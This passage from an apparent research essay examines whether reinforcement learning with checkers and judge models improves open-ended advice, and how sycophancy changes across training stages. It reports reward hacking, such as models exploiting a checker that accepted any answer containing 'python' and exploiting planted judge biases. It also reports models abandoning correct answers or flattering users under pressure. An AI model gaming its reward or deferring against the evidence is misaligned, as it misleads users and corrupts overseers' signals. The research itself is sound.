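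These findings weaken the HealthBench evidence for rubrics, since HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what an answer includes. But every judge in the experiments was a language model, the team ran each configuration only once, and the link to the rubrics' balance is a correlation. Nobody has yet shown that rebalancing the rubrics would fix the problem.

### When a flawed grader is better than none

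Defenders of the fourth view can reply that a grader does not have to be perfect. Without one, open-ended errors get no direct correction at all. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. A good answer earns 0.9 on average and a bad one 0.2, so training still favours good answers. The difference between the two rates is

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-,$$

where $\rho^+$ is the share of bad answers that the judge accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of good ones that it rejects. Here $J$ is 0.7. Under idealised conditions, Gupta and Joshi explain, random mistakes slow learning in proportion to $J$. There is no learning at zero, and below zero the model gets worse.

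Models can sometimes tolerate a lot of random error in marking. In one experiment, researchers reversed the marks on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% under correct marking. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed the marks on 30%.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. In a controlled set of arithmetic tasks, a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced true accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it, which may partly explain why dropping criteria at random helps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a rubric judge to study the same process. Gupta and Joshi describe one such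 experiment, in which models began exploiting six of the eight planted biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

A judge's accuracy before training is only a rough guide to whether it will improve a model. In one study, judges that were right at most 81% of the time left a model worse than it started, while those that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. Yet Scale's weak judge agreed with the panel on only 83% of medical criteria, and the model trained with it improved for a while before declining. *Judging the Judges* (2026) combines several judges to make the reward more dependable, because single judges favour answers for their length or position. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

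A flawed grader is therefore likely to be better than no grader if its mistakes do not depend on anything the model can easily control, or if the developer stops training while an independent measure is still improving. The comparison has to be made separately for each error. A judge that reads the restaurant answer might correct a model's habit of ignoring the user's savings, but also make the model more flattering than it would have been with no grader, because the judge gives warmer answers higher scores.

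### Tasks that experts can audit and questions of value

For much ordinary advice, experts could find and correct a judge's mistakes. An accountant can read a sample of the answers about the restaurant and notice that the judge passed one with an invented estimate. In medicine and science, each member of Mahmoud's panel agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agree with one another. In October 2026, Scale Labs announced DistressBench, a benchmark for which licensed clinicians wrote 718 conversations with people in distress, along with criteria for a good reply. It shows that experts can write usable standards for a sensitive kind of advice, though it is a test and not a training method. Experts would have to keep auditing the judge throughout training, because a judge that grades a model's early answers well may fail on later ones.

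No such audit can settle whether a family should move a frail parent into a care home against her wishes. Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 1.0 to protecting her safety and 0.9 to respecting her independence. Half of the model's answers recommend the move, half recommend that she stay at home, and each meets only the criterion it favours. The scores are then 0.53 and 0.47. GRPO standardises them to advantages of +1 and −1, just as it would if half the answers had solved an equation and half had got it wrong. Weights of 1.00 and 0.99 would produce the same advantages, so a preference that the rubric's author barely holds can affect training as strongly as a mathematical error.

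A developer could avoid favouring either recommendation by using criteria that both can meet, such as describing the risk of a fall accurately, asking what the parent herself wants and explaining what she would give up with each choice. Experts could audit a judge model on all of these criteria. The two recommendations would then earn equal scores, so the reward would improve the model's reasons but would not correct any existing lean towards one recommendation. If the developer decides to change that lean, a written policy at least lets other people read the decision and object to it.

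## Whether open-ended work improves along with checked work

Researchers have to vary the training problems and the reward separately to learn whether training on mathematics makes a model better at conversation. Developers usually change both at once, because they score mathematics with a checker and chat with a reward model. If the model trained on chat then converses better than the one trained on mathematics, either the problems or the reward could be the cause.

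### Mathematics practice and conversation

Yin and colleagues, whose results on MATH500 appeared earlier, designed their experiment to separate the two. Every run in their main comparison started from Qwen3-4B-Base, used proximal policy optimisation rather than GRPO, and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from either a checker or a reward model.

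They measured conversational ability with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In both tests, a judge model compares each reply with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects this score for reply length.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | none | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
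| Mathematics | checker | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects | checker | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects | reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | reward model | 78.6% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Both sides can cite this result. Those who expect correction to spread can point to the model's gains outside mathematics. It practised only mathematics, with a checker that read only its final answers, yet its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, also rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although its training problems included almost no code.

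People who think correction stays local can point to the difference between the mathematics run and the chat run. The two were level on MATH500, but the chat run won more than twice as often on AlpacaEval 2. On that test, mathematics training with a checker produced 45% of the gain that chat training did, and on Arena-Hard it produced 71%. More checked training did not seem to help either. General-Reasoner-4B, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. With more chat prompts, the score rose from 34.8% at 1,000 prompts to 46.4% at 3,000 and 61.2% at 5,000, though the larger sets also meant more updates.

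The reward model explains only part of the difference. Using it in place of the checker added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the questions from many subjects, but only 4.4 points with mathematics prompts. A reward model can rank correct answers to a question about business or history by how useful they are, whereas correct solutions to an equation differ little in ways a reader would care about.

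### What the win rates measure

The jump from 4.3% is hard to interpret because the model started as a base model, and part of the gain may come from learning to answer requests at all. DeepSeek-R1 is a loose comparison. It had already learned to act as an assistant before its RLVR stage on reasoning problems, and that stage changed its scores on the same two tests only modestly. The models differ greatly in size and the teams used different judges, but the contrast is what one would expect if much of the small model's improvement came from learning to behave like an assistant rather than from reasoning better about what people asked.

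The judge is another source of doubt, because its scores show only which answers it prefers. The reward model had learned from human preferences, so the chat run was trained on something close to what the test measures. Yin's team rescored three of the runs with a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. On AlpacaEval 2, it gave the mathematics run 8.9% and the chat run 21.9%, so the chat run still led, but by 13 points instead of 31. The chat run also still led on Arena-Hard, 77.0% to 62.8%, after a correction for length and formatting. These checks make it unlikely that one judge's quirks or a preference for long answers produced the result. They don't show that the preferred advice was sounder, since a reply that warmly praises the restaurant plan could win such a comparison.

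Some evidence suggests that mathematics training can undo part of what chat training achieves. Further training on mathematics with a checker lowered the finished chat model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2% to 52.2%, but its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 79.4% to 80.2%. Further training on questions from many subjects instead lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by less than one point. The apparent loss therefore depends on which measure of conversation is used and on how narrow the later training is.

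The pattern held in a model with 8 billion parameters. Training on mathematics with a checker raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.2% to 35.6%, while chat training raised it to 63.6%. Both models are very small by current standards. The researchers also limited each answer to 3,072 tokens and did not let the models reason at length beforehand. This left the models little room to check their work and backtrack, the habits that ought to transfer if the second view is right.

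### Transfer between kinds of causal question

Unlike win rates, causal questions can show which part of a model's reasoning has improved, because good advice depends on answering them correctly and some have exact answers. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues trained models on probability questions about causal graphs, which are diagrams of which variables influence which.

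Their questions are about associations, interventions or counterfactuals. For example, an associational question about restaurants is how often those with a terrace survive their first year. An interventional question is how likely a restaurant is to survive if its owner builds a terrace. A counterfactual question is whether a particular restaurant that had no terrace and closed would have survived with one.

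People easily confuse association with intervention. Suppose that half of a town's restaurants are on busy streets, and that 80% of those have terraces, compared with 20% of those on quiet streets. On busy streets 70% survive with a terrace and 60% without. On quiet streets the figures are 40% and 30%. Among restaurants that have terraces, the share that survives is

$$0.8\times 0.70+0.2\times 0.40=0.64,$$

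and among those without it is 0.36. A careless adviser would conclude that a terrace adds 28 points. But restaurants with terraces are mostly on busy streets, and building one does not move the restaurant. For an owner who might be on either kind of street, the chance of survival with a terrace is

$$0.5\times 0.70+0.5\times 0.40=0.55,$$

compared with 0.45 without, so the terrace adds only 10 points. Averaging over a variable such as the street is called marginalisation.

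Lu's team trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using either RLVR or SFT, and varied the level of the training questions. RLVR generalised better than SFT to new questions, both at the same level and at other levels, but only for some combinations of model size and training level, where the model was already fairly competent. In those cases, RLVR improved the model's strategy for marginalisation and reduced errors in intermediate calculations, and accuracy rose most on complicated questions.

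This is more specific evidence for the second view than a win rate, because the researchers could see which steps had improved. It also fits how GRPO works, since a model that never succeeds gets no signal. But every question was checkable and came with a diagram and probabilities. The owner who asks about a terrace supplies neither, and the hardest part of advising her is thinking to consider the street.

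### Judgment tasks for frontier models

Researchers outside the large companies can't run controlled experiments of this kind on frontier models. The evidence on those models consists of trends, which don't isolate the effect of RLVR.

Frontier models have long done worse on open-ended work than on checkable work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but that models performed much worse on "messier", less structured tasks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar divide inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an adversary.

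On 20 November 2026, METR published an update that tests judgment more directly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, and in the original plot the time horizon had doubled every four months.

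In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Feedback on this kind of work is slow, because a designer may not learn that an evaluation is too easy, or measures the wrong thing, until somebody has built it and run it on several models.

Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard of competence. In that case, the models improved a good deal in a year but still produced nothing that an expert wanted to use. A strict local view has trouble explaining this improvement, unless something other than RLVR caused it. But two verbal grades aren't enough to measure how fast the models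 are improving, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such arguments have no answer key, so the standard depends on human judgment, and a model can lose marks either by reasoning badly or by weighing considerations differently from the people who set the standard. The result is especially relevant to the fourth view, because a developer who wants a judge model to correct another model's arguments relies on the skill this task measures.

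### Success on real research work

Companies can also measure how often agents successfully complete requests from their own staff. The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These tasks were actual assignments from researchers, including any ambiguity in the original requests.

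Agents' success rates varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

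The agents did far better at communication than at serving code, even though programs can test serving code more easily than a written explanation. A simple local view would not predict this order. Serving code may simply be harder, since it has to work with a large existing system. Its failures may also be easier to see. A server crash counts as a failure straight away, while a fluent summary that leaves out the most important result can pass. If so, success rates on open-ended work are too high because its errors are hard to notice, which also makes them hard to correct. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to fix.

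The two sets of success rates also allow a rough estimate of how fast agents are improving at real work. Assume that the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount $b$ each time the length of a task $t$ doubles:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a-b\log_2 t.$$

The middle of the shorter band is about 2.8 hours and that of the longer band about 5.7 hours, which is one doubling. In March the log-odds fell from −1.21 to −1.90 over that doubling, so $b$ was 0.69. In October they fell from −0.16 to −0.62, so $b$ was 0.46. Solving for the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, or four times in five, gives these figures:

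| Length of task at which agents reach | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The length of tasks that agents completed 50% of the time doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than the four months in METR's original plot. The length they completed 80% of the time hardly grew, so agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

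The 80% estimate is uncertain because it extends the line far below the two bands that OpenAI reported. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% length would be 24 minutes, while the 50% length would barely change. But the writer Ramez Naam also reports, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, that the 80% length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks had implied. He puts the length at 16 minutes after allowing for impossible requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes in data from Google.

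Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Projecting METR's 80% horizon forward from a general index of AI capability gives a task length 33 times OpenAI's real-world figure and 41 times Google's. However, these task lengths are based on different people's working speeds. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's researchers estimated their own speed, this difference could reduce the OpenAI gap to a factor of about three. The benchmark figure is also projected rather than measured.

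Naam argues that the gap is growing. A difference in how time is measured would not cause that, but a change in the tasks could. If researchers give agents harder assignments as the agents improve, two-hour tasks in October would be harder than those in March, and the success rate on them would understate the agents' progress.

### User reports on GPT-6.2 Astra

Users' reactions to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 suggest what the gap looks like to them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collects reactions to new models on his site thezvi, describes it as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. One user reported that it finished a mathematical project he had worked on for two months with Opus 5.5. But at Every, a company of about 30 people that tries new models on its daily work, nobody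 who tested it went back to it. The team found that it wrote worse than its predecessor and stopped too soon on larger coding jobs.

These reports are anecdotes, and they conflict. Another user thought the model was as intelligent as the leading Claude models and wrote much more clearly, but had worse judgment. Others liked it for open-ended questions. It also set a record on TasteVal, a benchmark meant to measure research taste, although Mowshowitz passes on doubts that it does so and suspicions that some answers had leaked. People who post about a model are not a random sample of its users, and those who dislike its manner can easily underrate its judgment. At most, the reports show that users can find two models similar at problem-solving but quite different in judgment. That would be surprising if judgment followed automatically from skill at hard problems, but it doesn't show whether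 the gap between the two abilities is growing or shrinking.

### Whether the gap is widening

Whether open-ended work improves along with checked work depends partly on how one measures the gap between them. Suppose a model can complete 8-hour checked tasks and 1-hour open-ended tasks, and the length of the checked tasks it can complete doubles every four months, reaching 64 hours after a year.

| Open-ended length doubles every | Open-ended length after a year | Checked length divided by open-ended | Difference |
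|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 hours | 4 (down from 8) | 48 hours (up from 7) |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 8 (unchanged) | 56 hours |
| 6 months | 4 hours | 16 | 60 hours |

The difference in hours grows in every row, even where open-ended skill is improving faster. The ratio is more informative because it shows how long open-ended skill lags behind checked skill. Checked skill doubles every four months, so a ratio of 8, or three doublings, means open-ended skill is where checked skill was a year earlier. A ratio of 16 means a lag of 16 months.

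Comparing success rates can mislead in the opposite direction. If a model goes from 90% to 98% on a checked test and from 40% to 55% on an open-ended one, the gap shrinks from 50 points to 43. But the checked score had only 10 points left to gain. The odds of success rose more than fivefold on the checked test and not quite twofold on the open-ended one.

With OpenAI's figures, the change in the ratio of checked length to real-work length depends on the success rate used. If METR's four-month doubling had continued from March to October, the checked length would have grown 3.4 times. The real-work length at 50% success grew 2.6 times, so the ratio rose by only about 30%, which is too little to mean much given how rough the estimates are. At 80% success, the ratio rose by a factor of about 2.6. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* had found similar trends at both levels on METR's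 tasks, so the slower growth in dependable performance may be peculiar to real work. The higher level matters more for advice, because a researcher can throw away a failed experiment, but someone asking whether to give up a salary may act on a wrong answer without ever realising it is wrong.

Progress on checked tasks is also uncertain, partly because METR's time horizon for a single model can vary enormously with how METR scores cheating. There are signs that this progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to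 3 times. METR warned that the underlying index covers easily verified tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement. If the estimate is right, skill at open-ended work would also have had to improve about twice as fast as before to keep the lag from growing, and nobody has shown that it did.

On present evidence, skill at open-ended work is improving but remains well behind skill at checked work. The lag has probably grown for work that has to be reliable, and may be roughly steady for work where a 50% success rate is enough. This fits both Ord's prediction and Anthropic's, since a few months of slower growth could come before either a plateau or a continued climb.

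A better measurement would vary only the feedback and keep the difficulty constant. Researchers could prepare two versions of each of a set of real problems, such as diagnosing why an experiment failed. In one version, the model could run its proposed fix and see the result. In the other, it would have to commit to an answer before seeing any result. Experts would grade all the answers against what later turned out to be true, without knowing which model or person wrote them. Keeping the problems secret and giving the same ones to each new model would show whether the disadvantage of working without feedback was growing, and would avoid the drift in difficulty that affects tasks from daily work. To learn whether RLVR was responsible, developers would have to run the same test on checkpoints from just before and just after that stage.

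## Whether flattery, deference and values change during training

Improvement on open-ended tasks does not show that a model's biases are shrinking. Flattery doesn't lower a model's score on ordinary mathematics problems, so RLVR could increase or decrease it. To find out which happens, researchers need to measure bias in the same model just before and just after RLVR, using a method that doesn't require an answer key.

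### Three tests of sycophancy

One way to measure a bias is to change something that should not affect the answer, such as the user's opinion, and see whether the answer changes. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three published tests of sycophancy on several open models, using checkpoints that developers had saved after each stage of training.

SycEval tests whether a model abandons a right answer under pressure. It uses questions with known answers, 500 from grade-school mathematics and 500 from medicine. Suppose the model correctly answers 18 to a word problem. In separate trials, the user replies that the answer should be 24, claims to be an expert, adds a plausible argument or cites an invented journal article. The researchers also tried putting each kind of claim before the question. The score is the share of trials in which a right answer turns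 into a wrong one.

A test by Ethan Perez and colleagues measures how often a model echoes a user's opinions on politics, philosophy and research into language processing. Each item opens with a short biography of the user. In one, a researcher called Mark says he values work on interpreting the insides of AI models, then asks whether most such work is on the wrong track. The sycophantic answer is no, which matches Mark's view. A judge model discards replies that take no clear position. A score of 50% is neutral.

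ELEPHANT tests whether models protect the user's self-image too much when giving advice. A judge model checks whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem. For example, if a user asks how to tell his employer he is quitting to open a restaurant, a reply can validate him by calling the decision brave, avoid guidance by listing things to consider, or accept his framing by drafting the resignation letter without asking about his savings. Some of the test material comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong.

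Because the same judge also scored replies written by people, ELEPHANT has a human baseline:

| Who replied | Validates, advice questions | Avoids direct guidance, advice questions | Accepts framing, advice questions | Validates, posters whom readers had judged at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 19% | 63% | 7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final model | 89% | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Tülu 3 8B, final model | 61% | 94% | 96% | 53% |

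In the baseline, people also accept the user's framing most of the time. The models differ from people far more in how often they validate and how rarely they give direct guidance. Not all of that difference is error, because ELEPHANT can count a good reply as validating. For example, a good reply about the restaurant might acknowledge why the user wants to change his life and then tell him that the money will run out in four months.

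ELEPHANT also includes 1,591 disputes told from both sides. Each pairs a post whose writer was judged not at fault by readers with a retelling from the other party's side. A model that always sides with the narrator will say that neither party is at fault. The test checks for consistency, so it doesn't depend on an agreed moral theory, although in a few disputes both parties may really be blameless.

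### The step from preference training to the final model

OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both went through SFT, then preference training by DPO, then a last stage of reinforcement learning that includes RLVR. The difference between the last two checkpoints is therefore the closest thing available to a before-and-after test:

| Test | OLMo 3 7B before | OLMo 3 7B after | Tülu 3 8B before | Tülu 3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
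| Abandons right answers (SycEval) | 63.8% | 67.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Echoes opinions (Perez) | 81.8% | 93.5% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protects self-image (ELEPHANT average) | 87.9% | 86.8% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Five of the six flattery scores rose and one fell. If correction spread from mathematics to flattery, we would expect the scores to fall in most models. But most of the changes are small, and only one is large enough to look like clear harm. Among replies that took a side, OLMo 3 disagreed with the user's opinion 18.2% of the time before the last training stage and 6.5% of the time after it.

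RLVR may not have caused that change, because the stage also used other rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, describes the stage as a mixture of checked rewards and rewards from a judge model. For the Think version, which reasons at length before answering, the roughly 100,000 prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat. Yang's team tested the Instruct version, which came from a closely related pipeline, so its last stage probably also rewarded chat replies that a judge model scored highly. If the judge model gave higher scores to replies that agreed with the user, those rewards could have raised opinion sycophancy even if the mathematics training had no effect on it.

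Instruction-following is another possible cause. In the Think version, the last stage raised the score on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions, from 75.9% to 88.2%, a much larger gain than on most mathematics tests. A model trained to attend to every detail of a prompt may give more weight to the biography in the opinion test. Rerunning the stage without the chat prompts, and then without the instruction-following prompts, would show which matters.

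Tülu 3 is the cleaner case, because programs marked the answers to all of its RLVR prompts. All three of its scores moved by 1.5 points or less, and the change in each of the four parts of the ELEPHANT average was within the margin of error. The local view predicts this, but the test has two limitations. Tülu's RLVR stage was small compared with a frontier model's, and its opinion score started at 92.0%, which left little room for a rise, though plenty for a fall.

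An average can also hide changes that cancel out. In OLMo 3, the last training stage reduced how often the model validated posters whom readers had judged at fault, from 87.6% to 82.4%, but the model also became slightly more likely to avoid direct guidance and to accept the framing of the same posts. A developer might see the first change as an improvement, but it would not help the restaurant user much if the reply still avoided saying whether the plan was sound.

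The SycEval score has a different weakness. It counts only questions that the model first answered correctly, and training changes which questions those are. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and abandons 20% of those answers under pressure. Training then teaches it 20 more answers, and it abandons 80% of these. Its score rises from 20% to 37%, even though it has not become more deferential on any question it already answered correctly. This effect could explain part of OLMo 3's 4.1-point rise.

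### Flattery before reinforcement learning

Most of the sycophancy was present well before the last stage of training. Yang and colleagues also tested SmolLM3, a third open model, which had no RLVR stage. Across the three models and three tests, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 85% as high as the final model, and on average the two were about equal. SFT raised the ELEPHANT average from 52.9% to 83.9% in OLMo 3 and from 47.5% to 74.5% in Tülu 3. Preference training, which is often blamed for sycophancy, increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

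The researchers then looked for the source of the flattery in the training data. They took 450 opinion questions and recorded a model's internal activations for an answer that agreed with the user and for one that disagreed. The average difference between the two gave them a direction for sycophancy. When they added this direction to Tülu 3's activations, a judge's sycophancy rating for its replies to 20 new prompts rose from 21.5 to 41.8 out of 100, so in that model the direction affects behaviour. (In OLMo 3, the rating barely moved.)

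Next, the team measured how strongly each training dataset activated the direction. The four highest-scoring datasets in every model family were SFT datasets, and SFT supplied between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. Many of the highest-scoring examples described named people in warm language. The team could not score the reinforcement-learning stages this way because developers publish the prompts and rewards but not the model's answers during training.

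These results do not refute the theorems on how a biased reward amplifies flattery. In all three preference datasets, the preferred answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones did, as the theory predicts. Frontier models that had already gone through preference training also wrote much of the SFT data, so human preferences may have entered the open models indirectly. Still, if sycophancy is largely established by the end of SFT, what matters is whether RLVR removes it, and in these two models it mostly did not.

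### How firmly a model holds an answer

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that any test that counts changed answers mixes the influence of the user's claim with the model's initial confidence in its answer. The answer changes only if the influence outweighs the confidence. They therefore measured the two separately, using multiple-choice questions for which they could read the probability of each option directly.

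They call a model's lead over the claim its gap and the effect of the claim its push. With $p$ for the probability of an option,

$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{p(\text{model's own answer})}{p(\text{answer the user names})},\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap before the claim}-\text{gap after it}.$$

For the model to switch to the user's answer, the push has to be at least as large as the original gap. Suppose that only two options have any real chance, and that the user wrongly writes "I think the answer is B":

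| Model | Gap before | Push | Gap after | Probability of the right answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 73%, falling to 38% | wrong |
| After further training | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 99%, falling to 88% | right |

The trained model no longer gives in, so a test that counted changed answers would show less sycophancy, even though the user's unsupported opinion now has twice as much influence on the model. The larger gap also makes the model's mistakes harder to correct. If it starts with a wrong answer and a gap of 5, a user who correctly objects will also fail to change its answer.

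Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training after the base stage multiplied the typical gap by between 2 and 20, depending on the family and the questions. The models became much more confident, but their accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, changed by only a few points. Checks on models with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar results.

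Base models already deferred to some people more than others. The researchers attributed the same claim to different people and measured how far each version moved the answer. Base models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was almost always wrong, and more to a user who insisted than to a professor who insisted. The researchers then chose ten such comparisons and tested them in each model family on four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the released model ranked the two versions in the same order as its base model. The order appears to come from pre-training, with later training mostly changing how strongly the attributions affected the answer.

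The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't say whether B is correct, but adding it to the prompt shifted models' answers towards B at least half as much as a professor's endorsement of B did, and in some models just as much. Much of the models' deference to experts therefore seems to come from reading the letter rather than from weighing the expert's opinion as evidence. People show a similar bias, called anchoring, when a number they have just heard pulls their estimates towards it.

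### Giving way in conversation

A user can also object after the model has answered, and when a model giving advice stops being candid, it is often at this point. For example, the model tells a user that his savings will last four months, he replies that it is being negative, and the model then says that his plan has real promise.

Yao's team tested the objection "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives the model no reason to change its answer and no alternative. The base models changed no more than a fifth of their answers at nearly every level of confidence, and almost none of those they were most confident in. Every model that had gone through later training changed its answers more often than its base model did at the same level of confidence. The released models changed the answers they were least confident in more than half the time.

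The effect was stronger when the user named a different answer. Putting "I think the answer is B" before the question changed between 12% and 52% of the trained models' right answers, and sending the same sentence as a reply changed between 61% and 100%. OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, changed every one of the answers it had been most confident in. A model that changes its answer as readily when it is nearly certain as when it is guessing isn't updating on evidence, and Yao and colleagues call this compliance.

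OLMo 2 gave way to the plain objection more often at each stage of training, from SFT through DPO to the final stage, RLVR. According to the developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the model was rewarded in that final stage only for correct answers, as on mathematics problems, so the rise is harder to attribute to a judge than the one in OLMo 3. Weaker answers don't explain the rise either, because the model's gaps grew at every stage and the researchers compared answers held with equal firmness. In Tülu 3, by contrast, the SFT checkpoint gave way the most, and preference training made giving way less common.

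These findings also help explain why the two stage-by-stage studies differ. Base models had high SycEval scores in Yang's tests (59% to 78%) but resisted a plain objection in Yao's. Every SycEval challenge names a wrong answer, and half of the challenges come before the question, where base models already give weight to claims. A single SycEval score therefore combines two habits that arise at different points in training, and RLVR could reduce one while increasing the other.

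### Whether reasoning helps a model resist

The best evidence on the other side comes from models trained to reason at length. For *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in conversations of five turns. The models had to defend a position in a debate, challenge a question that assumed a stereotype, or correct a false belief built into a question, while the user kept pressing. The score is the average number of turns before the model gave way, so higher is better. Two pairs allow a comparison between an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model from the same company:

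| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending a position | 4.16 | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.97 |
| Challenging a stereotype | 1.99 | 2.72 | 1.23 | 2.31 |
| Correcting a false belief | 2.88 | 3.21 | 2.92 | 2.98 |

The reasoning model resisted longer in all six comparisons, as would be expected if correction spreads, and the gains on stereotypes are large. Hong and colleagues conclude that optimising a model for reasoning makes it more resistant to undesirable views.

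The comparison does not isolate the effect of RLVR. R1's training also included SFT and preference rewards. OpenAI has not published o3-mini's full training recipe, and the model may differ from GPT-4o in many other ways. The developer also mattered at least as much as reasoning. On stereotypes, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not part of either pair, scored 2.73, level with R1 and more than twice GPT-4o's score.

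The debate task is also a doubtful measure of candour. The researchers told each model which side to take and to keep to it, so a model could score well by obeying. The user objected four times with the same sentence, which contained no argument. A model with firmer answers would hold out longer against this even if it gave the user's disagreement as much weight as before.

Some of the advantage also depends on how the developer words the instructions. Hong's team repeated the tests with four other prompts, including one that told the model not to be sycophantic. On stereotypes, both reasoning models kept their lead under every prompt. In correcting false beliefs, R1 stayed ahead of V3 throughout, but o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o under all four new prompts, so its small lead in the table seems to depend on the prompt used there.

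When a model failed to correct a false belief, it was often still able to identify the belief as false. Asked directly whether the belief was true, the models correctly said it was false in 51% to 75% of these cases, depending on the model. Those failures reflect the models' disposition rather than a lack of knowledge. The chat models often agreed at once, while the reasoning models tended to offer structured arguments and context before they gave way, which a user may find harder to recognise as flattery.

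Written reasoning also does not guarantee that a model has set the user's opinion aside. Yao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt lowered accuracy by as much as 36 points. The models wrote out reasons for the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion.

This leaves a gap in the evidence on the point where the two sides disagree most. The before-and-after tests covered models that answered without long reasoning, and Yao's team read only the probabilities of the first letter. Hong's team tested models that reason at length, but did not compare the same model before and after RLVR. Someone who expects self-checking habits to protect a model from flattery can fairly reply that none of these studies gave a model time to use those habits and then measured what RLVR had added.

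### Political stances and moral verdicts

A bias in values is harder to define than flattery, because people disagree about what an unbiased answer would be. Researchers can still measure whether training moves a model's stance. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) did this with 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. Models answered each question five times at many points during training, and a judge model classified every answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

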